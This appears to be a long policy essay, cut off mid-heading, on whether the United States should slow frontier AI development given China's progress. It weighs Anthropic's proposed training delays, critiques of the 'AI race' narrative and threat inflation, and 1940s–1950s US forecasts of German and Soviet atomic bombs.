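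Anthropic adopted a shorter wait of 14 days for itself. It also postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Better security makes American models harder to steal, so a company that slows down may regain some of the lost time as a longer lead.

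The proposed wait would probably set a company back by less than the wait's full length, since researchers could keep working with the older model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If a company lost all of that help for 90 days, it would do about 45 days' worth of work and fall 45 days behind. It would lose only the newest model's help, so the delay should be shorter, and several such delays could fit within a six-month lead. The delay would grow if future models sped up research much more, approaching the full 90 days in the extreme case, but this is also the case in which Amodei most wants the wait.

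In response to the worry about China, Amodei argues that the United States has other ways to restrain it and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, according to thezvi's summary in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He backed three export-control bills alongside the safety rules. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that, under the plan, stricter controls would preserve the American lead and so give companies room to develop their models more carefully.

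### Whether slowing down is a gift to China

Trump rejected the September essay within days. He called the push for a slowdown part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Sacks had already given the reasoning, saying that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes his remark to respond to it.

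The best version of this objection is that a slowdown uses up the lead immediately and with certainty, while the controls that should restore it depend on Congress, customs officers and foreign governments. Chips had been leaking through those controls for years. If Washington slows its companies first and then fails to enforce the controls, it will have lost some of its lead without getting anything in return.

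Amodei's limit on slowing down partly meets this objection, because it forbids a total delay longer than the lead. The limit is hard to apply, though, when estimates of the lead range from three to nine months. A stronger reply, from 80,000 Hours, is that China keeps up only with American help, so the United States can slow China by withdrawing that help. ChinaTalk likewise concludes that slowing down is more compatible with keeping the lead than many people think, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* predicts that safety rules will shorten the lead too little to matter.

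Other critics think Amodei concedes too much to the race. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports. thezvi wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined it. The question is useful because it separates two objections to a pause that Amodei makes together. If he would accept a universal pause, competition with China is his main reason for continuing. Otherwise, his case for building the technology rests on its benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely, and China matters less to that case than it seems.

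### Whether holding China back is containment

Chinese officials and state media focused on the other half of the plan, holding China back. KPBS reports that Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused Amodei of "fearmongering", and that the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for containing China. The Commerce Ministry defended distillation as a common practice and said Washington wanted a monopoly on the AI industry.

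These statements serve Beijing's interests, but their description is fairly accurate. Anthropic does want to keep China well behind, and says so. It is harder to say whether a government can hold a rival back and also win its cooperation. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States restricted China's access to the chips it needs. Bauschard adds that Beijing could see an overwhelming American lead as a reason to act before it loses the chance.

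Anthropic replies that talks on safety are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage, because it can then offer more and demand more. The events of 1946 count against this, since the United States had a monopoly on the bomb and still could not get an agreement. A more recent case gives the claim a little support. In September 2026, while its export controls were in force, Washington set up a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents. The controls evidently did not rule out a small agreement that required little of either side. Limits on the pace of development would require far more of China, which would be accepting them while it was behind.

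The New Indian Express makes a related point using a mathematical model of a two-player race from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the model's outcomes, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. This outcome ends if the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as more damaging, but cutting its chip supply does not end it. On that basis, The New Indian Express faults Amodei for spending three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. The criticism is fair as far as China's motives go, but chip controls can also work without changing those motives, because a laggard with too few chips may sprint and still not catch up.

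### Anthropic's own interest

Anthropic competes with the companies it wants to restrict. Karpf pointed out that when Amodei published the September essay, Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and preparing to sell shares to the public. Shultz regards distillation as a commercial concern that Amodei presents as a national security threat. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, has been open about the commercial side. He said in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that American hardware should not help Chinese data centres reach the frontier or compete with American companies abroad.

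If distillation saves Chinese companies months of work, stopping it both protects Anthropic's sales and lengthens the US lead. Anthropic's support for the controls is therefore weak evidence that they are needed, since the company would have a commercial reason to support them even if they weren't.

The domestic half of the plan is better evidence of sincerity because it would constrain Anthropic. Amodei wants regulators to be able to block its training runs and releases, and he does not want compliance with the rules to shield it from lawsuits. Anthropic also delayed its next model before any law required it to. Even so, strict rules may burden a leading company less than its smaller competitors, which is why Amodei proposes to exempt smaller companies. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI endorsed the September essay within two days, but *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to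 Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic for the detailed proposals in November.

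## The case that parity alarms mislead

Advocates of speed and caution disagree about how to use a lead, but both treat China's progress as urgent. Other writers think that much of this urgency comes from fear and self-interest, and that measurements of the gap do not justify it.

### How large a lead would be enough

Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI who studies Chinese AI, set out this view in detail after Amodei's September essay. People in Washington who could not tell Qian how large a lead would be enough still wanted tighter controls on China first, so that the United States would feel more comfortable with pacing. Qian inferred from the policies they supported that their real answer was "the larger, the better". No lead can satisfy that standard, so "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against slowing down.

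The objection works best against people who want a bigger lead before they will slow down at all. Amodei doesn't require a lead of a particular size, because he limits slowing to what the existing lead allows.

Qian also thinks that the alarm no longer reflects the measurements. Over the previous year, people in Washington kept saying that China was catching up, even though evaluations repeatedly showed Chinese models behind American ones. This is suggestive but not conclusive, since a rival whose lag shrinks from nine months to six is catching up while still behind. But members of Trump's cabinet have sounded the alarm without claiming that the gap is small. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) plays clips of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying that China is "trailing substantially" and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum saying that the United States cannot lose "the AI arms race".

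Qian says this happens because people mix the gap between models with other comparisons that favour China. Some of these concern inputs to AI, such as talent, electricity and data, and others concern what happens after a model is built, such as how widely businesses use it. Qian calls the mixture the "but China" bundle and argues that most of it has little to do with who builds the most capable models.

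### Talent, electricity and other signs of catching up

Qian cites research on 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019, which found that 87 were still at US institutions in 2025. This counts against the common worry that Chinese researchers are going home, which people support by pointing to returnees such as Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot AI, and Yao Shunyu, chief AI scientist at the Chinese technology company Tencent. Chinese labs also pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones and have fewer chips for testing new ideas. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff.

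The figure of 87 covers people who had already left China by 2019, so it doesn't measure how many younger researchers never leave. 80,000 Hours reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and that more and more of them are staying there to work. DeepSeek's small staff is also ambiguous evidence. A company that stays within months of the frontier with so few people may be very good at research, or very good at quickly following others. Qian argues more persuasively that even if the United States were losing talent, the loss would be too slow to change much during a temporary slowdown.

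The other common example is electricity. China generates about twice as much as the United States, and training and running AI models takes a lot of it. Qian replies that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity and that China has less per person than the United States, but neither fact is much help in estimating how much power Beijing could direct to data centres. A better reply is that AI also needs advanced chips and memory, and China is short of both. Cheap electricity lets Chinese companies run less efficient chips, but it doesn't make up for the shortage.

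This holds for a slowdown of a few months, but it is less certain for the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese chipmakers aimed to raise their output of advanced chips from 20,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) a year to 100,000 within one to two years. If they come anywhere near that, China's spare electricity will start to matter.

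Qian argues that data gives China less of an advantage than people assume, because Chinese makes up only about 1.1 percent of web content and labs in both countries train mostly on the same Western internet.

The evidence on adoption is mixed. Chan testified that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. A Foreign Affairs essay, which the news site Minval Politika summarised in Russian, argues that the United States is well ahead in putting AI to use. American companies use cloud computing more than twice as much as Chinese ones, and some small Chinese hospitals that tried to use DeepSeek's model had no computer systems to collect the data it needed. Both could be right, since a download shows that a developer somewhere wanted a free model but is weak evidence of how well Chinese hospitals and factories use AI.

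Graham Webster of Stanford University argues in Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?* that both countries have a lead, if a lead means that users can do something with one country's models that they can't do with the other's. American models can do some harder tasks, while Chinese models let users run a fairly strong system on their own computers without asking the developer's permission. A claim that China is "closing the gap" therefore depends on which users and tasks the speaker has in mind.

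### What China is trying to build

Many American warnings assume that China is racing toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match or outperform humans at most cognitive tasks. Chan told the committee that Chinese policymakers instead want to use AI to improve manufacturing, healthcare, scientific research and government services, and that they are particularly interested in robots and other physical uses. Company spending fits this account. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

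DeepSeek and Alibaba both talk about achieving AGI, and Chan did not say that China is uninterested in the frontier. He attributed its focus on efficiency and adoption partly to shortages of chips and capital. This matters for forecasting because a government that focuses on practical uses out of necessity could change course once the shortages ease, while one that prefers those uses may not.

Official documents support Chan's account. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive plan for using AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Beijing also has not tried to take central control of the country's compute, which it would need to run a large AGI programme of its own.

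Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, has made the most sustained argument that the story of an AI race with China comes largely from the United States. *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 paper, examines the claim that China is racing the United States to superintelligence to secure lasting dominance, and concludes that it is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote this conclusion with approval in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke added that a race to AGI does exist, but that it is between American companies.

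"Fiction" is a strong word, because China plainly does compete with the United States. The claim that Beijing is sprinting toward a single decisive invention is more doubtful. In an earlier paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned about the rhetoric of a race and separated its risks from those of an actual race. They worried, for example, that developers would cut corners. But they also accepted that the rhetoric reflected real changes, including China's announcement that it aimed for global leadership in AI.

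### Who has used the race, and for what

American companies have cited Chinese competition to support many different requests. In 2017, according to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI sought billions of dollars in government funding, warning American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In its submission on the 2025 AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times while arguing for faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules for training data.

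Politicians have used the argument in the same way. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) coins "Regulation Sacrifice" for the view that a country should minimise rules on its own developers because outpacing its adversaries matters more. Its examples include Senator Ted Cruz, who said when announcing a 2025 hearing that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to saddle developers with European-style rules.

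Companies have also drawn opposite conclusions from the race with China. Anthropic wants to beat China by denying it chips. Nvidia, which sells the chips, has called export controls "misguided" and says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each company's conclusion suits its business, though that doesn't show that either is wrong. Their disagreement shows that the goal of beating China settles little about what to do.

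Self-interest is probably not the whole explanation. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks) attributes the narrative largely to officials and commentators treating AI as a national security matter because it has both civilian and military uses. People who think of AI this way can see every Chinese advance as a threat even if they have no financial stake in it.

### How threats become inflated

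Political scientists use the term "threat inflation" for presenting a rival's capability or intent as greater than the evidence supports. Threat inflation can be sincere. Rendall and colleagues think that some people who promote the AI race believe in it, while others may be exaggerating on purpose. The test is what the evidence supported when the forecaster made the forecast, so a wrong forecast does not prove inflation.

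One proposed cause is that the people who know most about a threat are often those who gain from alarm. Weapons makers, armed services and intelligence agencies can see information that voters can't, and they can win larger budgets by reading it pessimistically. Rendall and colleagues, citing the political scientist Jack Snyder, compare the technology industry's lobbying over China to past cases of this kind. AI companies have unusually good information about the frontier, but much less about Beijing's intentions, on which the claim of a race depends.

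Worst-case planning can inflate a threat even if everyone involved is honest. Planners reasonably ask how bad things could get, but their answer can turn into a prediction as it passes from office to office. This happened to the 1954 date between Nitze's group and the National Security Resources Board.

Combining cautious assumptions also produces a forecast that is much less likely than any one of them. Suppose China is 8 points behind on some index and closing the gap by 2 points a year, which puts parity four years away. A cautious planner might assume a gap of 5 points and a closing rate of 3, which gives 20 months. If each assumption has a one-in-ten chance of being that bad or worse, and the two are independent, the chance of both is one in a hundred. Anyone who sees only the 20-month figure will think it is much more likely than it is.

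Electoral politics also gives politicians a reason to raise alarms. They risk less by warning of a danger that never arrives, since they can say the warning worked, than by dismissing one that does. They can also accuse opponents of complacency, as John F. Kennedy did in 1960 over a "missile gap" that turned out to favour the United States. The incentive weakens when voters fear the remedy too, as many Americans now fear fast AI development.

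### Why the alarm could still be right

None of these mechanisms shows that a particular warning is false. Anthropic would profit from a crackdown on distillation, but Chan, who is sceptical of the AGI race, also describes large distillation campaigns by Chinese labs and says OpenAI and Google DeepMind have documented them too. A forecaster's motives are a reason to check the forecast more carefully.

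Forecasters also err by predicting parity too late. In 1948, the CIA's best guess for the date of the first Soviet bomb was nearly four years too late, though Washington had strong reason to fear one.

Chinese aims may already be changing. The AI+ Initiative left out AGI, but the Five-Year Plan that China released in March 2026 included a line about exploring "development paths" toward it. Transformer reads the cautious wording as a sign that Beijing has not committed to any approach. Yet Chan's testimony shows that Beijing can commit quickly when it feels threatened. After Washington restricted China's access to chips, Beijing turned a long-standing industrial policy into what Chan calls a "Manhattan Project-like program" for making its own. China could also reach parity without deciding to race, if companies such as DeepSeek caught up for commercial reasons.

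The most serious problem for the sceptics is timing. If Chinese models are about six months behind, a US government that waited for proof of a Chinese sprint might have only months to respond, and new data centres take years to build. The sceptics' partial answer is that a national AGI programme would need enormous numbers of chips in a few places, which foreign intelligence agencies would probably notice, though they would be much less likely to notice a better algorithm. Investors had little warning of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day.

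### Telling inflation from insurance

A government can sensibly insure against an unlikely event, so advocates of speed do not have to prove that China is racing. Some evidence would still help to distinguish prudence from exaggeration of the threat.

The forecaster's record is the most useful thing to check. An honest forecaster should sometimes be too early and sometimes too late, and should revise the date when the evidence changes. Anyone who moved the parity date earlier because Kimi K3 ranked high in July 2026 should have been willing to move it at least part of the way back once newer American models overtook Kimi K3.

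According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*, Tang Jie of the Chinese company Zhipu AI warned that the gap with the United States might be widening, soon after the company had raised money on the Hong Kong stock market. A company courting investors would normally prefer to say the opposite, which makes the warning more credible. But Chinese executives also want Washington to relax its chip controls, so they may gain by looking weak.

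Whether speeding up is good insurance also depends on the risk it adds. Suppose it would cut the chance of China dominating the world through AI from 10 percent to 6, but raise the chance of humans losing control of AI from 5 percent to 8. If the two outcomes are equally bad and only one of them can happen, the total risk falls from 15 percent to 14. If the chance of losing control rose to 10 percent instead, the total would be 16 percent, and speeding up would make things worse. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to raise the risk of losing control considerably, because it would take time and money away from safety research. Protecting American models from theft and monitoring Chinese chip production carry much less of this risk, and both are useful whether or not China is racing.

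Finally, advice that depends on a closing gap should change when the gap does. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told the Senate in 2018 that restricting innovation in areas like facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In August 2026 he was still calling for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". If he replied that China has been a serious competitor throughout, his argument would rest on a permanent rivalry, and a forecast of when China will catch up would add nothing to it.

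## Estimating a rival's first bomb: Germany and the Soviet Union

A parity date can justify acceleration only if someone can forecast it. Americans tried to forecast the first German atomic bomb and the first Soviet one in the 1940s, and made opposite mistakes. In 1942 they feared a German bomb within about a year, just as Germany was giving up serious work on one. In the summer of 1949 they expected a Soviet bomb in 1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949.

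The Soviet forecast should have been fairly easy. As Gordin points out, the Americans were watching one rival and one technology, and they already knew how the technology worked.

### Why American scientists thought Germany was ahead

Houghton's *The Principal Uncertainty* (2013) shows that by the summer of 1942 American scientists agreed Germany was ahead, though their estimates of its lead ranged from six months to three years. On 22 June Arthur Compton, the physicist then leading American bomb research, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew about plutonium, an artificial element that can fuel a bomb, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. The first American bombs were not due until a year later.

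The scientists had good reasons to worry. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. Germany had captured a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which helps sustain the reaction in a nuclear reactor. It had also probably seized a large stock of uranium ore in Belgium. Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading physicist, had turned down several American job offers in 1939 and gone home.

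There was much less evidence of what Germany was doing than of what it could do. On 1 June 1942 the physicist Leo Szilard passed on a story that the Germans had started a chain reaction, which a friend had heard from the son of a German physicist. By mid-July Compton was describing what was probably the same story as "apparently reliable information". He guessed that the reaction had been running for two or three months, and calculated that a large German reactor could supply one radioactive bomb a day to make British factories uninhabitable. Some scientists in Chicago sent their families to the countryside that Christmas because they feared such an attack. In reality, German scientists were still some way from a chain reaction two years later.

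The Americans' own progress also frightened them, because it made a German bomb seem closer. In the first half of 1942 they learned that a bomb would need less material than they had thought, and they more than tripled their estimate of its power. They assumed that the Germans could make the same discoveries, although the American results were not evidence of Germany's actual progress.

That same June, the German uranium committee decided that separating the type of uranium needed for a bomb was too difficult in wartime, and turned to reactors to power ships. Heisenberg later estimated that Germany spent about 5 million marks on nuclear research during the war, compared with perhaps 200 to 300 million on rockets.

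### What Alsos found in 1944

In 1943 the US government put General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, in charge of atomic intelligence. His organisation sent a team of scientists and intelligence officers, code-named Alsos, to follow the Allied armies through Italy and France.

Alsos entered Strasbourg on 25 November 1944 and found several German physicists hiding in a hospital, dressed as medical staff. They would not talk, but they and their colleagues had left thousands of papers, including gossip between scientists. From these, Alsos learned that Germany had not separated any useful amount of bomb uranium and had only recently begun work on a reactor, whereas the Americans had had a working one since December 1942. Samuel Goudsmit, the chief scientist of Alsos, concluded that the Germans were about as far along as the United States had been in 1940. In December an American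 agent, Moe Berg, attended a lecture by Heisenberg in Zurich with a pistol and orders to kill him if a German bomb seemed close, but he did not use the pistol.

The Manhattan Project continued at full speed. Fear of a German bomb had been the key motive for most of the scientists who pushed for the project, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), but by then there were other reasons to finish it, including the war with Japan. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) adds that this fear had been easing since 1943, and that many of the scientists had begun to worry about the post-war world instead. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined because of the German threat, left Los Alamos once it had gone, but very few of his colleagues did. Alsos also carried on, with more staff and the new task of keeping German scientists and uranium away from the Soviet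 Union.

*Are you really in a race?* treats the Manhattan Project as a sprint that its supporters began by mistake. They were wrong about Germany, but starting was still a reasonable precaution in 1942, because nobody could rule out a German bomb and Hitler would probably have used one. That justification had disappeared by December 1944, but this did not slow the work.

### How the Soviet date settled on 1953

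Because Germany had failed to build a bomb despite its strong industry, Groves wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union would need decades. But Germany had barely tried, so its failure was poor evidence of how long a government that tried hard would take.

Official forecasters were less extreme. The Central Intelligence Group, which became the CIA in 1947, made the first official estimate in October 1946. In late 1947, an interagency committee chaired by the CIA took over the estimates. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) and Houghton trace the dates.

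| Estimate | Earliest date | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | 1950–53 |
| December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but "doubtful" before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| July 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 20 September 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The analysts' 1946 estimate was the closest, even though they had the least information then. Steury observes that their later work made the estimate more precise but less accurate.

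The CIA made the last of these estimates, which again gave mid-1953, three weeks after the Soviet test. A US Air Force plane had picked up radioactive debris from the test on 3 September, during a routine flight from Japan to Alaska (Burr 2009). Truman announced the test three days after the CIA's estimate.

Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, told Congress in October that the estimate had been wrong by only "a few months". He was measuring from mid-1950, a date he had called only "remotely possible" in the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948). The test came ten months before that date and nearly four years before the date the CIA had considered most probable. A forecaster who gives two dates three years apart can always point to the closer one afterwards, unless he has also said how likely each is.

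### Uranium, the American timetable and export controls

The CIA had no agents inside the Soviet Union, and by March 1948 it was getting no useful scientific information from there. Its analysts therefore tried to estimate Soviet progress from things they thought they could measure.

The analysts began with uranium. According to pre-war geological surveys, the Soviet Union had no rich ore. The best American-controlled ore was at least half uranium, while some Soviet ore contained only 1 or 2 percent. In June 1947 the analysts estimated that the Soviets had 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserve. They concluded that the Soviets could be running at most a small experimental reactor, like the one the Americans had started in December 1942.

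The analysts then applied the American timetable of about 31 months from the first reactor to the first bomb test. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gave January 1950, which they called the "absolute lower limit" for a single Soviet bomb.

The American interval between first reactor and first test was a very good guide to the Soviet programme, although Steury considers American experience a poor guide overall. The first Soviet reactor started up on 25 December 1946, and the test followed 32 months later. An analyst who had known about that reactor and used the American interval would have forecast a bomb in early August 1949. The June 1947 calculation used a start date about five months too late, so its forecast was late by about the same amount.

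The much larger error came from assuming that the Soviets would move more slowly than the Americans had. Analysts assumed this partly because of uranium and partly because the United States had, since April 1946, restricted exports of equipment that the Soviets could use to process it, such as vacuum pumps and heat-resistant steel. In March 1948 they assumed that these controls were working and inferred that Soviet atomic plants were already running close to capacity for lack of equipment. Steury thinks this belief probably explains why they expected the first test in 1953 or later. They were treating their own government's policy as evidence of conditions in the Soviet Union, with little independent evidence that it was working.

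### The calcium from Bitterfeld

The best evidence against the uranium estimate came from a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. In December 1946 an engineer told the Americans in Berlin, unprompted, that the plant had started making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day for shipment to the Soviet Union. Henry Lowenhaupt, an analyst in Groves's intelligence section, recalls in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* that this was the lead the section had been waiting for. Very pure calcium can be used to extract uranium metal from its ore, and Steury notes that so much of it could only have been for nuclear use.

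By January 1947 the plant was shipping 30 tons of calcium a month, while the entire United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. That summer a source inside the plant supplied shipping papers for three rail cars of calcium bound for Elektrostal, near Moscow, where a captured German team was producing uranium. The CIA tested samples and confirmed that the calcium was pure enough for uranium production, and wartime aerial photographs supported the source's production figures.

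Analysts calculated from the amount of calcium that the Soviets could be making as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month, which would use up their estimated 2,200 tons of reserves in about three years. Either the Soviets had more uranium than the geologists thought, or they were buying calcium that they could not use. In the same June 1947 report, the analysts acknowledged that the calcium was evidence of two large plutonium reactors, but they trusted the geologists' estimate and argued that Soviet reserves could not support a project of that size.

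The analysts were wrong about the reserves, because the Soviets had been mining usable deposits in the Urals since 1946. The Soviets knew their own mines much better than the Americans did, so such a large order for calcium should at least have made the analysts doubt a pre-war survey. The order alone did not prove that the uranium existed, since a government might order materials before it has a use for them.

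Lowenhaupt blamed hubris. Steury suggests that many analysts were scientists who trusted hard data and were not used to relying on secret sources. Houghton puts more weight on organisation. After the war, the United States broke up Groves's intelligence service and scattered its work among agencies that withheld information from one another. That probably did harm, but it doesn't explain Bitterfeld, where the CIA had the information and discounted it.

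The analysts eventually raised their uranium figures without changing the date. In July 1948 they decided that Soviet reserves were larger than they had thought and forecast more bombs by 1955, but they still expected the first one in mid-1953. A State Department official's note accompanying the July 1949 estimate put Soviet production, including ore from Germany and Czechoslovakia, at 570 to 850 tons of uranium oxide a year. At the upper end, that is about 720 tons of uranium a year, or 60 tons a month, the same as the maximum calculated from the calcium. The government's own figures no longer showed much of the shortage that had helped to justify a late date.

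The same official wrote that solid intelligence was at last replacing "educated guesses". Much of it concerned heavy water, which the Soviets were producing on a large scale. If they used only heavy-water reactors, they could not make enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951. Reactors can also use graphite, but the Americans had not heard even a rumour of the Soviets making or buying the right kind. According to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet project, had told Stalin in 1946 that they had chosen graphite because it was quicker.

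### What generals, physicists and industrialists expected

People outside the CIA gave dates ranging from the late 1940s to the 1960s and beyond.

| Forecaster | When they made the forecast | Expected first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard | October 1945 | 1951 |
| Irving Langmuir, chemist | November 1945 | Late 1948 |
| Leslie Groves | November 1945 | 1960–65 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 1951 |
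| Arthur Compton | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee | July 1948 | January 1951 |

In September 1945 Groves told the War Department that the Soviets would need seven to ten years to build a bomb at a normal peacetime pace. Two months later he told the Senate they would need 15 to 20 years, and more likely 20.

Groves had asked American industrialists about Soviet industry, as Houghton (2014) describes in *(W)Archives*. An official at DuPont, the chemical company that built the American plutonium plant, told him that Soviet workers at an ammonia plant in Moscow had let machinery "pound itself to death". But in June 1945 DuPont's president, Walter Carpenter, said that the Soviets could build a plutonium plant in as little as four or five years, by 1949 or 1950, if they had the basic plans. The Soviets did take the plutonium route, with a good deal of help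 from their spies. Carpenter's estimate was nearly correct, but Groves became more confident in a much longer one.

Bethe and Seitz had worked on the Manhattan Project but published their forecast openly. They considered each country's motives, scientists, industry, starting point and access to uranium, and concluded that several countries could build a bomb in about five years. The date they predicted was about two years too late, roughly half the CIA's error.

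The military services disagreed in ways that suited their interests. Gordin notes that the Air Force, which would deliver American atomic bombs, favoured an early Soviet date, while the Navy, which may have feared obsolescence, favoured a late one. Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010) reports that the Joint Chiefs of Staff expected a bomb in the mid- to late 1950s and says only the Air Force got it right. The Air Force deserves only part of this credit, because in July 1948 its intelligence branch also endorsed the CIA's estimate of mid-1953.

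### Why people with more secrets gave later dates

Gordin finds that people with more access to secret information tended to expect the Soviet bomb later, and that the less informed guesses were more accurate. Groves knew more about the American project than anyone. He knew how hard it had been to build the factories and that a secret Anglo-American trust controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium. The physicists knew that Soviet scientists could master the physics, which many of the physicists thought was the main obstacle.

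Groves was right that uranium and industry would be obstacles. Gordin argues that they delayed the Soviets most, but that Groves underestimated what Stalin would do to overcome them. Stalin could strip factories from Eastern Europe, search Central Asia for uranium and let civilians go without. Groves's secret information was mostly about the difficulty of the task, and gave him little idea of how much Stalin was willing to sacrifice.

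This doesn't show that secrets generally make forecasts worse. The sample is small, and Groves was also an engineer, so his profession may explain his pessimism about Soviet industry just as well as his access to secrets does. Compton and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer also gave late dates, but Bethe, who had been an insider at Los Alamos, came much closer. The CIA's forecast would have been better if its analysts had given more weight to their secret source at Bitterfeld.

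Gordin's other finding, that "having the bomb" was a vague phrase, applied to Soviet statements too. In November 1947 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, said that the secret of the atomic bomb had "long ceased to be a secret". This was largely true if the secret was how to build one, but the Soviets did not test a bomb until nearly two years later.

The popular estimate of "five years" was also confusing because people counted from different dates. Those who gave that answer in 1945 often gave it again in 1947 and 1949, so their predicted date kept moving later. Bethe and Seitz in 1946 and the CIA in 1948 both put the Soviet bomb about five years away, which meant 1951 for the physicists and 1953 for the CIA. In making their estimates, the physicists gave more weight to Soviet science, while the CIA gave more to the shortage of uranium.

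### Spies, and knowing that a bomb was possible

The forecasters left out Soviet espionage almost entirely. Groves knew more about it than most, but seems not to have allowed for it. CIA analysts believed until at least 1950 that the Soviets had gained nothing from penetrating the Manhattan Project, and thought the lack of rich ore would cancel any benefit anyway. Early that year the British arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had passed secrets from Los Alamos to Moscow.

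Burr estimates that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two. Without it, they would probably have tested a bomb between August 1950 and August 1951. Szilard, Bethe and Seitz would then have been about right, but the CIA's most probable date would still have been two or three years late. Ignorance of the spying therefore explains at most about half of the CIA's error.

Hiroshima gave the Soviets another advantage by proving that a bomb would work. In September 1945, 300 scientists at Los Alamos warned that this knowledge would let another country skip much of the American research and catch up within a few years. Hitler, who had lacked this knowledge, concluded that atomic weapons would come too late for the war and put the money into rockets. Stalin could order a huge programme without taking a scientific gamble.

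Even with this knowledge and the help of spies, the Soviets took four years from Hiroshima to build a bomb, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project's three and a half years or so. The war had devastated their economy, and they had to find their own uranium. Fast-following seems only to have made up for these handicaps.

A simple forecast would have been more accurate than the CIA's. If Stalin started a full-scale effort after Hiroshima and worked at the American pace, he would have a bomb in early 1949, a prediction about six months too soon. But Compton had made a similar assumption about Germany in 1942, when he credited the Germans with American knowledge and a serious effort to use it. He was wrong because Hitler, unlike Stalin, had not ordered such an effort.

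## Projecting Soviet bombers and missiles

The Soviet Union also needed aircraft or missiles that could carry its bombs to the United States. In the 1950s American analysts overestimated both, predicting several times as many heavy bombers as the Soviets ever had and then up to 125 times the actual number of long-range missiles. In the 1960s they predicted too few missiles.

Forecasts of Soviet bombers and missiles are easier to score than those of the first bomb, because US intelligence agencies put numbers and years into National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs). An NIE is the agencies' agreed written judgement on a question, with any dissents in footnotes.

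### How an air show became a fleet of 700

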